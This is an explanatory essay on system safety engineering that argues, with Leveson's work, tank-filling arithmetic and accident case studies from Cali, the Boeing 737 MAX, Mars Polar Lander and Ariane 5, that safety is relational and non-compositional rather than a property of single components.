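# Safety as an Emergent Property of Systems

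## Hazards, failures and the older model of accidents

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep aircraft, chemical plants, railways and other complicated systems from killing people or doing other serious harm. For most of the twentieth century, engineers focused mainly on the parts, choosing strong materials, fitting spares and testing devices until they rarely broke. A group of safety engineers, the best known being Nancy Leveson of MIT, argues that sound parts are no longer enough. In their view, safety emerges from how parts, operators and organizations interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting one part alone. If they are right, an engineer can learn fairly little about the whole system from a guarantee about a single component, whether a valve or an AI model.

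### The vocabulary, in a small plant

In a simple example, a pump pushes corrosive liquid through a valve into a tank. A sensor measures the level, and a small computer called the controller shuts the valve when the liquid reaches a mark near the top. An operator watches a screen and can stop the pump by hand. Together these components, including the operator, make up the system. The environment is everything outside the system that affects the outcome, such as the wind or the people who live nearby. A specification states what a component must do and under what conditions. For example, the valve might be required to close within two seconds of the command at any flow up to 50 litres a second.

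A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as death or injury. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, also cites a planned mission to an icy moon, where the engineers' list of losses included contaminating the moon with organisms from Earth and failing to collect the scientific data.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. In the small plant, liquid outside the tank is a hazard. If the yard is empty and the drain takes the spill, no loss follows, but the designers cannot assume the yard will be empty. Many engineers use the word more loosely, for anything that could lead to harm. Leveson objects that this would make an aircraft in flight a hazard, and no designer of an air traffic system can keep the aircraft on the ground. She reserves the word for states the system should never enter, such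 as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

Whether a condition counts as a hazard also depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system. She advises drawing it around the conditions that the designers can control. For example, people at a plant can decide where workers take their breaks, but they can't control the wind. At the Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, trailers stood too close to a unit that handled highly hazardous material.

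A component fails when it does not meet its own specification. Drivers who brake too late and hit the car in front cannot say that their brakes failed, if the brakes did all that their makers designed them to do. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a stated time and under stated conditions:

R(t) = P(the component meets its specification from time 0 to time t, given the stated conditions).

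Failure and reliability, as Leveson defines them, are measured against a purpose. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin points out that they apply only to systems with goals, whereas safety also applies to systems without them.

A failure or a hazard can occur without the other. If the valve jams shut, it has failed, but production stops and nothing spills. Now suppose the valve works and takes two seconds to close, and the mark leaves room for 40 litres below the rim. The old pump delivers 10 litres a second, so at most 20 litres enter while the valve closes. The plant then buys a pump that delivers 30 litres a second. Up to 60 litres can now enter, and as much as 20 can spill over the rim. No component has failed, since the controller sent its command on time, the valve closed in two seconds and the pump delivered its rated flow.

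Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and adds that the two can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

### What a proof about the controller establishes

Verification means showing that a component meets its specification. Testing does this for a sample of cases, while formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible run of a model of the component, under stated assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove that whenever the sensor reading reaches the mark, the controller sends the "close" command within a tenth of a second. The theorem is only about readings, so it remains true if crust on the sensor holds the reading down and the tank overflows. It also remains true after the plant installs the bigger pump.

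Computer scientists would call that theorem a safety property, a term that can cause confusion. A formal safety property states that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up within a finite part of a run. More exactly, a run is an endless sequence of states, and a property is a set of permitted runs. The property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no permitted run shares. "The controller is never more than a tenth of a second late" qualifies because a single late command violates it permanently. "The valve eventually reopens" does not, because the valve might still reopen no matter how long an observer has waited.

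In a formal safety property, "bad" means only whatever the person who wrote the property chose to forbid. "The controller never closes the valve" is a valid formal safety property, but a controller that satisfied it would flood the yard. System safety, by contrast, means freedom from losses in the system as it is operated.

Engineers can bring the two closer by proving something about the whole plant, for instance that the liquid never passes the rim. The proof then needs a model of the pump, and it works only if two seconds of flow fit into 40 litres, so the pump can deliver at most 20 litres a second. Having that assumption written down is real progress, but somebody still has to remember it when the plant orders a new pump.

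### Accidents as chains of events

Most safety methods in use are based on the idea that an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next until the loss occurs. Leveson illustrates this with a pressurized tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its working pressure, and fragments injure people or damage equipment. To prevent the loss, engineers break the chain somewhere. They can coat the steel, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up mesh to catch the fragments.

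Several methods apply this model. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences forward. An event tree also runs forward, branching from one initial event according to whether each protection works. A fault tree runs backward from an unwanted event, which the analyst writes at the top. The analyst then works out what could cause it, joining the causes with "or" where any one would be enough and with "and" where all must occur together.

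In the small plant, the tank overflows if the operator fails to stop the pump after the valve sticks open or the controller sends no signal. Suppose the valve sticks once in 1,000 fillings, the controller fails equally often, and the operator misses one such event in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance of an overflow is about (0.001 + 0.001) × 0.1, or two in 10,000 fillings. Adding a second valve in line with the first makes the "valve sticks" branch of the tree negligible, because both valves stick together only once in a million fillings. This cuts the total by about half, leaving the controller as the branch for the engineer to address next.

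The process industry also uses the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's drawings and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

The older model suited electromechanical machines. Their parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure, often independently of one another. The designs were also simple enough that analysis and testing could find most bad interactions before anyone used the machine. The remaining danger was mostly from parts breaking, which engineers could reduce effectively with spares and thicker steel.

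They were never complete answers. If the same crust jams both valves once in 10,000 fillings, the pair fails a hundred times more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson gives the example of the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, where flaws in the design and maintenance of the blowout preventer defeated its redundancy.

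The fault tree above misses the bigger pump for a different reason. Nothing broke, so the tree has no box for it. An analyst could add a box for "flow above 20 litres a second", and a HAZOP team that asked about "more flow" might well think of it. So the logic of these methods does not rule such cases out. Leveson argues that fault trees fall short if they focus on component failure, which she says they usually do in practice.

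### What changed

Leveson estimated in 2026 that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. She dates the trouble with them to the 1970s, when computers began to take over control. She wants to add to the old assumptions rather than discard them, because people still die when parts break.

Software is the largest of the changes. A program does not wear out. Leveson describes it as the design of a machine without the physical machine. An expert on autopilots decides what an autopilot should do, a programmer without that expertise writes the instructions, and a general-purpose computer carries them out. When the result is dangerous, the program has usually done exactly what the programmer intended, and the fault is in the requirements, which were wrong or incomplete. A spare copy does not help, because it contains the same instructions. Using extra versions can even add problems.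 On one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem found in flight testing came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Some data support the claim about requirements. Robyn Lutz, whose work Leveson cites, examined 387 software errors found during integration and testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interfaced with the rest of the system. Leveson goes further and traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements. Lutz's findings are consistent with that broader claim but cannot establish it, because they cover only two spacecraft and no accidents.

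The parts of systems have also become more tightly coupled, meaning that there is little slack between them and a disturbance in one quickly reaches another. Steel and wiring used to limit how many connections a designer could build. With software, the limit is how much the designer can understand, and designers can exceed it without noticing.

Operators' work has also changed, from running the process by following steps to mostly supervising the automation that runs it. Their typical mistake now is to take an action that would be sensible in a different situation from the one they are in.

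### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 of the 163 people on board died. The crew had expected to fly past the airport and turn back to land. The approach controller offered them a straight-in landing on runway 19, and they accepted, which left them little time to prepare. Their chart used the letter R for Rozo, a radio beacon close to the runway. One of the pilots entered R into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a chosen route, and the aircraft turned left toward Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away.

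Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), from the Colombian aviation authority, explains how this happened. The Colombian government had given both beacons the same letter, and they shared a frequency. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the navigation data, followed an industry standard that allows no duplicate entries. It gave R to Romeo, because Bogotá was the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. A pilot could call up the beacon that the chart labelled R only by typing ROZO. The aircraft flew east for about a minute, still descending, before the crew turned back toward the runway, and by then mountains lay between the aircraft and the runway. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the voice recording ends. The computer's memory showed no loss of function in the aircraft's last ten flights.

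The crew broke an American Airlines rule that required pilots to check the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. So the crew, which is a component in the broad sense, did not meet its specification, although the computer did.

Two events in the story are beyond dispute: a pilot asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach, and later a pilot typed R. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), lists seven ways to connect them:

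- The pilot skipped the other pilot's check.
- The pilot did not verify what the entry would do to the flight path.
- The chart and the computer used different names for one beacon.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that letter.
- The airline had not trained its crews on duplicate beacons or on the logic of the computer.
- Jeppesen had not told airlines how its charts and its database differed.
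- No single world standard governed such databases.

Each link suggests a different repair, paid for by a different party. Two of the links need qualification. The computer did list beacons by distance, and Romeo was the nearest on its list, but Rozo, which was nearer still, was not listed. On training, the official findings, which the FAA keeps online, describe the airline's information about the hazards of flying in South America as adequate, but they also state that nobody had told the crew that the two Rs were different beacons.

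The investigators named four probable causes, all concerning the crew. They listed the computer's logic and the mismatched names as "contributing factors". CBS News reported in *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault* that a US federal jury later assigned 75 percent of the blame to American, 17 percent to Jeppesen and 8 percent to Honeywell, which made the flight computer.

Such a ranking is hard to justify logically. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) used the facts in the Colombian report to draw a graph of everything that was necessary for the crash. The graph contained more than fifty events and states, and they knew of no generally accepted, logic-based method for sorting the important ones from the rest. They also noticed that all four probable causes would still have been true if the aircraft had cleared the ridge and landed safely.

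In their graph, the seven links are conditions that had to hold together, and none of them explains the turn alone. The confusing names would have done no harm if the pilots had checked the entry, and the missing check would have done none if R had meant Rozo. This corrects Leveson's 2004 claim that, according to formal logic, each link fully explains the sequence. In her 2011 book she makes the milder claim that each could serve as an explanation. The graph strengthens the case for her practical advice to look for all of them.

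The historian of science Peter Galison sees a similar tension in accident reports generally, between accounts that end at one critical action in one place and accounts that widen to include organizations and their cultures.

### Where the systems view came from

The alternative has several sources. Systems theory dates from the 1930s and 1940s, when Norbert Wiener in control engineering and Ludwig von Bertalanffy in biology looked for ways to study wholes that are hard to divide into separate parts. In the 1950s American aerospace engineers, including C. O. Miller and Jerome Lederer, founded the discipline of System Safety to deal with missiles and military aircraft. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "system accident" for losses that arise from interactions among components. Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk in Denmark, described safety as the responsibility of people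 at every level, from plant staff to legislators, and argued that ordinary cost pressure moves organizations toward the limits of safe practice. Leveson's 2004 paper built on Rasmussen's account of the upper levels. Rasmussen had still modelled the events themselves as chains, but Leveson extended the idea of control to the machinery and its design, and named the resulting account of accidents STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

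## What it means to say that safety is emergent

Leveson takes the word "emergent" from hierarchy theory, a branch of systems theory that describes a complicated thing as a stack of levels, each more complex than the one below it. In Leveson's example, an apple's cells form one level and the whole apple forms another. The apple has a shape, but the word "shape" doesn't apply in a description of only single cells, so the shape is emergent at the level of the whole apple.

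Constraints link the levels. The cells in an apple hold one another in place, which keeps the fruit in shape. Hierarchy theory associates emergent properties with such limits on the freedom of the parts. Engineers impose these limits on purpose. The doors of an automated train could close at any moment, so the designers require a closing door to reverse when something blocks it. The systems theorist Peter Checkland, on whom Leveson draws here, holds that control always means a higher level imposing constraints on a lower one.

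### The valve argument

Leveson's case for calling safety emergent concerns a single valve in a plant. She gives it in almost the same words in her 2004 paper and her 2011 book, and it has five steps:

1. An engineer can find out how reliable a valve is by examining the valve, because reliability concerns only whether it meets its specification under given conditions.
2. Whether the valve helps to cause a hazard depends on how it relates to the other components.
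3. Examining the valve alone does not reveal those relationships.
4. A statement about "the safety of the valve" is therefore meaningless unless it comes with a plant.
5. Safety is therefore an emergent property of the whole plant.

The first four steps hold up well, except that "meaningless" is too strong. People who call a ladder safe understand each other because they assume an ordinary house and an ordinary user. "Incomplete" would be more accurate. Leveson herself uses a milder word in a footnote to the book, where she calls a component's safety "undefined" outside a specific environment.

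The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. An engineer can't find the weight of a plant by examining one valve either, but weight is not emergent in any interesting sense, because the engineer can weigh every part and add up the results. To show that safety is different, Leveson needs a case in which the engineer knows the specification of every component and still can't tell whether the plant is safe, and such cases are easy to construct.

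### Two plants from one list of parts

Suppose a company runs two sites, and each site has two filling lines like the one in the small plant. Every valve closes in two seconds. Each site has one pump that delivers 10 litres a second and one that delivers 30. Each has one tank with room for 40 litres between the mark and the rim, and one with room for 80. The two sites bought the same parts, but their engineers connected the pumps to the tanks differently.

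| Site | Pump (litres a second) | Room below the rim (litres) | Inflow while the valve closes (litres) | Spill (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| North | 30 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| South | 10 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| South | 30 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Every component at both sites meets its specification, yet the north site is safe and the south site pours corrosive liquid into the yard. The controller's delay of up to a tenth of a second adds at most three litres to the spill and doesn't change which line spills.

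This example supports two claims. The first is that safety is relational, because the statement "this component is safe" is neither true nor false until somebody supplies a context. The valve on the fast line is safe at the north site and unsafe at the south site, though it is the same model and works equally well at both. "Safe" is more like "compatible", which depends on what the valve is used with, than like "steel", which describes the valve alone. Leveson makes the same point with a gun, which may be both safe and reliable when fired in an empty desert but is just as reliable and not safe when fired in a crowded mall.

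The other claim is that safety is non-compositional, meaning that the specifications of the components do not settle whether the whole is safe. Write c₁ to cₙ for the specifications, and write "north" and "south" for the two ways of connecting the parts:

Safe(c₁, …, cₙ, north) is true.

Safe(c₁, …, cₙ, south) is false.

A rule based only on the specifications would classify both sites the same way, and it would be wrong about one of them. So no such rule can be right about every site, however many components the engineer inspects and however carefully. This fills the gap in the fifth step of the valve argument.

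Safety is both relational, meaning that it depends on a system's surroundings, and non-compositional, meaning that the properties of the parts alone don't determine it. A property can have one of these features without the other. Weight is relational, since a valve weighs less on the Moon, but in any gravity a plant weighs as much as its parts put together. An apple's shape doesn't depend on its surroundings, but it is non-compositional because the same cells in another arrangement would make a different shape.

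### Whether anyone can derive safety from the parts

A much stronger claim is that safety is irreducible, meaning that nobody could derive it even from a full description of the parts and their interactions. Philosophers call such a property strongly emergent. Their usual candidate is consciousness, and they disagree about whether there are any real examples. A weakly emergent phenomenon, such as a traffic jam, does follow from the parts and their interactions, although people may be surprised by it or may have to work through the interactions step by step to see it.

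Leveson's wording can suggest that safety is strongly emergent. In 2004 she wrote of "emergent or irreducible properties", and her book keeps the word "irreducible". But on the same page of the book, she says the apple's shape can eventually be explained in terms of its cells. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, argues that Leveson means something different by "irreducible" from what philosophers of science usually mean, since she expects hierarchy theory to explain what generates the higher levels. The essay places her close to the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, for whom an emergent property is one that the parts lack but that depends on how they are composed and how they interact. This reading seems right, and it makes safety weakly emergent.

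The two sites show that safety is not irreducible in every system. A filling line does not spill as long as

flow rate × closing time ≤ room below the rim.

Anyone who has the parts list and the piping diagram can check all four lines in a minute. The derivation for an airliner would be much longer, but engineers still depend on there being one. If safety did not follow from the parts and their interactions, nobody could find a hazard by studying a design, and engineers would have to build the system and wait for accidents. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, STPA, would fail too, because it starts from a description of the controllers and their connections. Engineers who use contracts go further and try to derive the safety of the whole system from what each component assumes and guarantees.

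In practice, the derivation often cannot be done. According to Leveson, studying a system piece by piece assumes that separating the pieces does not distort the results, that each piece behaves the same alone as in the whole, and that the rules for combining the pieces are simple. The filling lines satisfy all three assumptions, but nuclear plants do not. Rasmussen found over many years that when engineers improved some local feature of a plant, people adapted in ways nobody had predicted.

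Statistics can describe a system with a vast number of interchangeable parts, like the molecules of a gas, because the averages are reliable. Leveson puts software, organisms and organizations in a class that systems theorists call organized complexity. These systems are too complicated to analyze completely, and their structure makes averages unreliable. Even 30 components that are each either on or off have more than a billion possible combined states. But analysts are limited here by time and knowledge, and better tools can let them analyze more.

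Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define emergence differently in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which aims to persuade AI developers to stop treating safety as a property of a model. They call a property emergent if its description is compact at the level of the whole system but needlessly complicated at the level of the components. For example, "no tank overflows" is a short requirement for the whole system, but to put it into the valve's specification, an engineer would have to list the longest permissible closing time for every combination of pump and tank. The idea is related to Leveson's, since Checkland also held that the upper level provides a simpler description of the lower one.

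This definition has the advantage of taking no position on what anybody can derive. It also supports the sensible advice to write a safety requirement at the level where it is short. But it is too broad, because it would count the temperature of a gas as emergent. Temperature is simple to state for the whole gas and hopeless to state molecule by molecule, yet in an ideal gas it depends only on the average energy of the molecules, however they are arranged. Kroll and colleagues add that safety engineers trace the emergence of safety to interactions among components, which distinguishes safety from temperature better than the short description does. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have not agreed on where to draw the line between emergent and ordinary phenomena either. Engineers don't need to settle that dispute, because the relational and non-compositional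 claims are enough to explain why checking the parts is not sufficient, and simple arithmetic with a few litres can establish both claims.

### Reliability also depends on conditions

A critic might object that the contrast with reliability is unfair because reliability also seems relational. Its definition includes the phrase "under the stated conditions", and a valve that closes in two seconds in summer may take five in a hard frost.

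Leveson partly concedes this in the same footnote, calling her contrast something of an oversimplification because heat or magnetic interference can change how reliable a component is. She replies that engineers can still define and measure a component's basic reliability in isolation. A test bench can reproduce a temperature, a pressure and a flow before anybody has designed the plant, but a safety test would also have to reproduce the pump, the tank and the people in the yard, which would amount to building the plant.

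This reply has some merit, but it leaves only a difference of degree. The manufacturer could stamp on the valve "no overflow on any line where two seconds of flow fit below the rim". This statement about safety includes its conditions, and it would be true of a working valve still in its box.

Another problem is that Leveson compares the reliability of a component with the safety of a system, but the reliability of a system is also non-compositional. In the earlier fault tree, two independent valves are in line on one pipe, and both stick only once in a million fillings. If an engineer moves them to two parallel pipes into the same tank, the flow continues when either one sticks, which happens about twice in 1,000 fillings. The second arrangement fails about 2,000 times as often with the same two valves.

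Safety and reliability both depend on how a system's parts are arranged. They differ in that reliability is judged against a specification, and safety against losses. A whole plant can therefore meet its specification and still hurt people if the specification leaves something out.

### Components that are dangerous almost anywhere

Another objection is that some things are plainly dangerous whatever the context. An engineer doesn't need to see a factory's plans to reject a detonator that goes off when somebody drops it.

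Some parts are dangerous in almost any setting, and engineers should reject them early. Their danger is still relational, because "dangerous in almost any setting" is itself a summary of many settings. Leveson's warning is about the opposite verdict, that a component is safe, since a component that is perfectly safe in one system may not be safe in another.

Calling a component safe everywhere takes far more evidence than calling the detonator dangerous almost anywhere. The engineer can judge the detonator by considering the usual places where people keep detonators, but showing that a component is safe everywhere means ruling out danger in every possible setting, including those nobody has thought of yet. Even water isn't safe everywhere, since it reacts violently with sodium. Engineers can therefore reject bad components one at a time, but they can't assemble a safe system just by approving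 good ones. Kroll and colleagues similarly treat component checks as necessary but insufficient for assessing a system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent test of these claims is the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee majority staff's 2020 *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one test turn, pilots felt the resistance of the control column slacken where the US regulator, the FAA, requires it to be smooth. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

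MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

An earlier version of MCAS had flown on a Boeing military tanker. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing presented that version's successful record to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX. If so, Boeing inferred that a subsystem safe on one aircraft would be safe on another. The relational claim rules out that inference.

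The official reviews only partly support this account. The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel judged that Boeing should have highlighted MCAS to the FAA as new, because it differed in important ways from the tanker's version.

The House Transportation Committee documents that in 2013 a group of Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a function already on the older 737s. One of them wrote that stressing that MCAS was new could mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times and had called it new.

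The tanker and the MAX both had software called MCAS, but Boeing changed part of the software as well as its surroundings, so comparing the two aircraft is not a clean test of the relational claim. Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds. Insurance Journal (2020), citing a government timeline, reported that MCAS took up two lines of text in 482 slides at a meeting in May 2012. In 2016 Boeing extended it to a wide range of speeds.

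Boeing's assumptions about the crew are a better test. For earlier 737s, which had no MCAS, Boeing had assumed that crews would respond in a certain way to a false angle-of-attack reading. On the MAX, the same fault could also make MCAS push the nose down, and JATR found that this invalidated the old assumptions under certain conditions. Boeing had carried them over without formally validating them. An assumption that may have been reasonable on the older aircraft became dangerous because Boeing had added MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic.

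The certification rules are relevant to the claim that safety is non-compositional. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires it to show only that the changed parts and the areas they affect meet the standards. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. It also found that the rule did not adequately address the cumulative effects of changes or how systems and people fit together, and did not require an analysis of all the interactions across the aircraft. JATR recommended evaluating every change from the point of view of the whole aircraft. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

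The case also counts against the idea that safety is irreducible, because people had worked out the danger from the parts and their interactions years before the crashes. Boeing engineers questioned the reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and the following year someone asked whether pilots could counteract repeated activations. The House Transportation Committee found that colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and dismissed some of them, and that Boeing did not pass them on to the FAA because no rule specifically required it to. The FAA's own review of the aircraft (2022) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

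The 737 MAX crashes are weaker evidence against the older methods than they might appear, because in both crashes a sensor gave false data, which is a traditional component failure. A traditional remedy was also available. JATR pointed out that MCAS did not compare sensors with each other or limit its own authority, and that Boeing had missed a chance to use fail-safe techniques already in the official guidance. Kroll and colleagues discuss the MAX as an example of bad incentives, and use other disasters to show that safe components can make an unsafe system.

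## Accidents in which no component failed

The 737 MAX crashes began with false data from a sensor, so they do not settle whether an accident can happen in a real system when every component works. Leveson calls such an event a component interaction accident, because it arises from interactions among components that each met their specification. The components may be machines, programs or people. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and may cause others to fail. Leveson points out that engineers usually treat such failures as random events. An unsafe interaction, however, is a design flaw that can recur under the same conditions.

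### Perrow's system accidents

In 2004 Leveson called these losses "system accidents", a term she took from Perrow, who had used it for accidents in which several failures, often small ones, interact in a way nobody foresaw. Leveson's category doesn't require any failure. Perrow set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. There the feedwater pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed.

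Perrow attributes such accidents to two features of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling, and his explanation fits both definitions. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. An assembly line has little of it, because a stoppage at one station visibly leaves the next without work. A system is tightly coupled if its steps must follow a fixed order, the process can't be paused, and there are few substitutes for a missing part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

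A nuclear plant is complex, which produces surprises, and tightly coupled, which leaves operators no time to work them out. Perrow called some accidents in such systems "normal" because he concluded that they were inevitable, and he argued for abandoning nuclear power. Leveson is more hopeful. She thinks engineers can find and control unsafe interactions, which is the idea behind STAMP.

### A reactor in England

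Trevor Kletz's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981), a safety newsletter for the chemical company ICI, described an accident at another company's plant, which made a chemical in batches. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed heat by turning the reactor's vapour back into liquid. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere on the plant, the computer had to sound an alarm and leave every control as it was.

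On the day of the accident, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were, as its requirements specified, so the water kept flowing at a low rate. The operators checked the oil level, but by the time they found it was normal, the reactor had overheated. The relief valve opened as designed and released the reactor's contents into the air.

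Leveson uses this accident as her main example of one with no component failures. Kletz originally reported that the low-oil signal was false, a detail she leaves out. Something in the sensor or its wiring presumably did not meet its specification, so the example does not fully fit her own definition.

A weaker version of her claim still holds. If the oil had really been low, an accurate signal would have frozen the controls at the same moment, with the same result. A better sensor would have prevented the accident that day, but the plant would still have been vulnerable to a real fault during the same few minutes of a later batch. A second computer would have had the same instruction and frozen the controls too.

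The missing constraint applied to the reactor as a whole. Whenever the reactor contains catalyst, enough water must flow to carry away the heat, even during an alarm. Freezing the controls is sensible when a plant is running steadily, but a batch that has just received its catalyst is not in a steady state.

A team had done a HAZOP-type study of the plant, but they had treated the computer as a "black box" and hadn't asked what it would do in each situation. Kletz recommended asking what the computer would do for every deviation, considering each fault separately for each phase of operation, and looking at independent back-up systems. He distinguished these "faults of analysis" from faults in the equipment or the program, and suspected that they were the most serious hazard the new computers had brought.

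### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, investigated. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000) sets out a likely sequence:

1. The lander's three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while it hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that had to signal when the foot touched the ground. The jolt of unfolding also made the sensors signal briefly, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds. Engineers had seen this in tests.
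2. The software had to read each sensor 100 times a second and treat two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It took the jolt in at least one leg for a touchdown and stored that result.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar reading allowed the software to act on a touchdown. The software first had to reject any sensor that was signalling at that moment, since it must be broken. The jolt was long over, so the sensors passed.
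4. The software then had to stop the engines as soon as any healthy sensor had registered a touchdown. A delay of more than 50 milliseconds after a real landing could have tipped the lander over. It found the stored result and stopped the engines in mid-air.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second (50 miles an hour).

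The board could not confirm any of this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures that the board found plausible, including loss of control and ground too rough for the design. But tests on a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, were persuasive. Engineers unfolded its legs twice at Martian temperatures. By their analysis, one leg would have triggered an early shutdown in the first test and two legs in the second.

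More sensors would have made things worse. The designers let any one leg stop the engines, so that a dead sensor in another leg couldn't tip the lander over. This protects against a sensor that misses a real touchdown, but it also gives a false touchdown three chances. Three of the six leg deployments in the 2001 lander's tests would have caused a shutdown. If that is roughly the chance for each leg, and the legs behave independently, then:

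P(early shutdown with one leg) = 0.5

P(early shutdown with three legs) = 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

Six deployments are far too few for a precise estimate, but the direction doesn't depend on the number. A spare computer running the same program would also have stopped the engines.

This time the missing constraint had been written down, in the requirements for the whole lander. Use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height engineers later raised to 40 meters. The requirements also had the software start reading the sensors well before the lander reached that height, to keep the load on the processor steady. When engineers wrote the software specification from these requirements, they included the early reading but left out the height limit. The software for the 2001 lander needed one extra line, which cleared the stored result before each new check.

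People had several chances to notice the flaw. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent when reviewers went through the code two weeks later. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running but did not detect the false signal, because someone had followed an incorrect drawing and wired the sensors wrongly. Technicians fixed the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The flaw was discovered only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still stopped.

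### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives an unusually definite explanation because searchers recovered the two units relevant to the failure from the swamp and savanna around the launch pad.

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference units, one active and one spare, to measure its position in space and its movements. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful afterwards, but Ariane 4's engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could avoid a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept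 it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

Ariane 5 also flew a different path, on which horizontal speed built up five times faster. The alignment software calculated a number related to that speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too big, so the software raised an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot carry out an operation.

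| Component | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment software | Run for about 40 seconds after lift-off | Ran, and raised an exception after about 30 seconds |
| Spare inertial unit | Report any exception, store the details and shut down | Reported, stored and shut down |
| Active inertial unit | The same | The same, about 0.05 seconds later |
| Main computer | Switch to the spare if the active unit failed and the spare was working; steer by the data | Could not switch; took the active unit's error report for flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit |
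| Self-destruct system | Fire if the boosters tore away from the main stage | Fired |

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the practice of shutting down a unit after an exception to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and relying on the spare makes sense if a circuit has burnt out. On this flight, the spare was useless because it was running the same program under the same conditions, and both units were shut down although their hardware was working normally.

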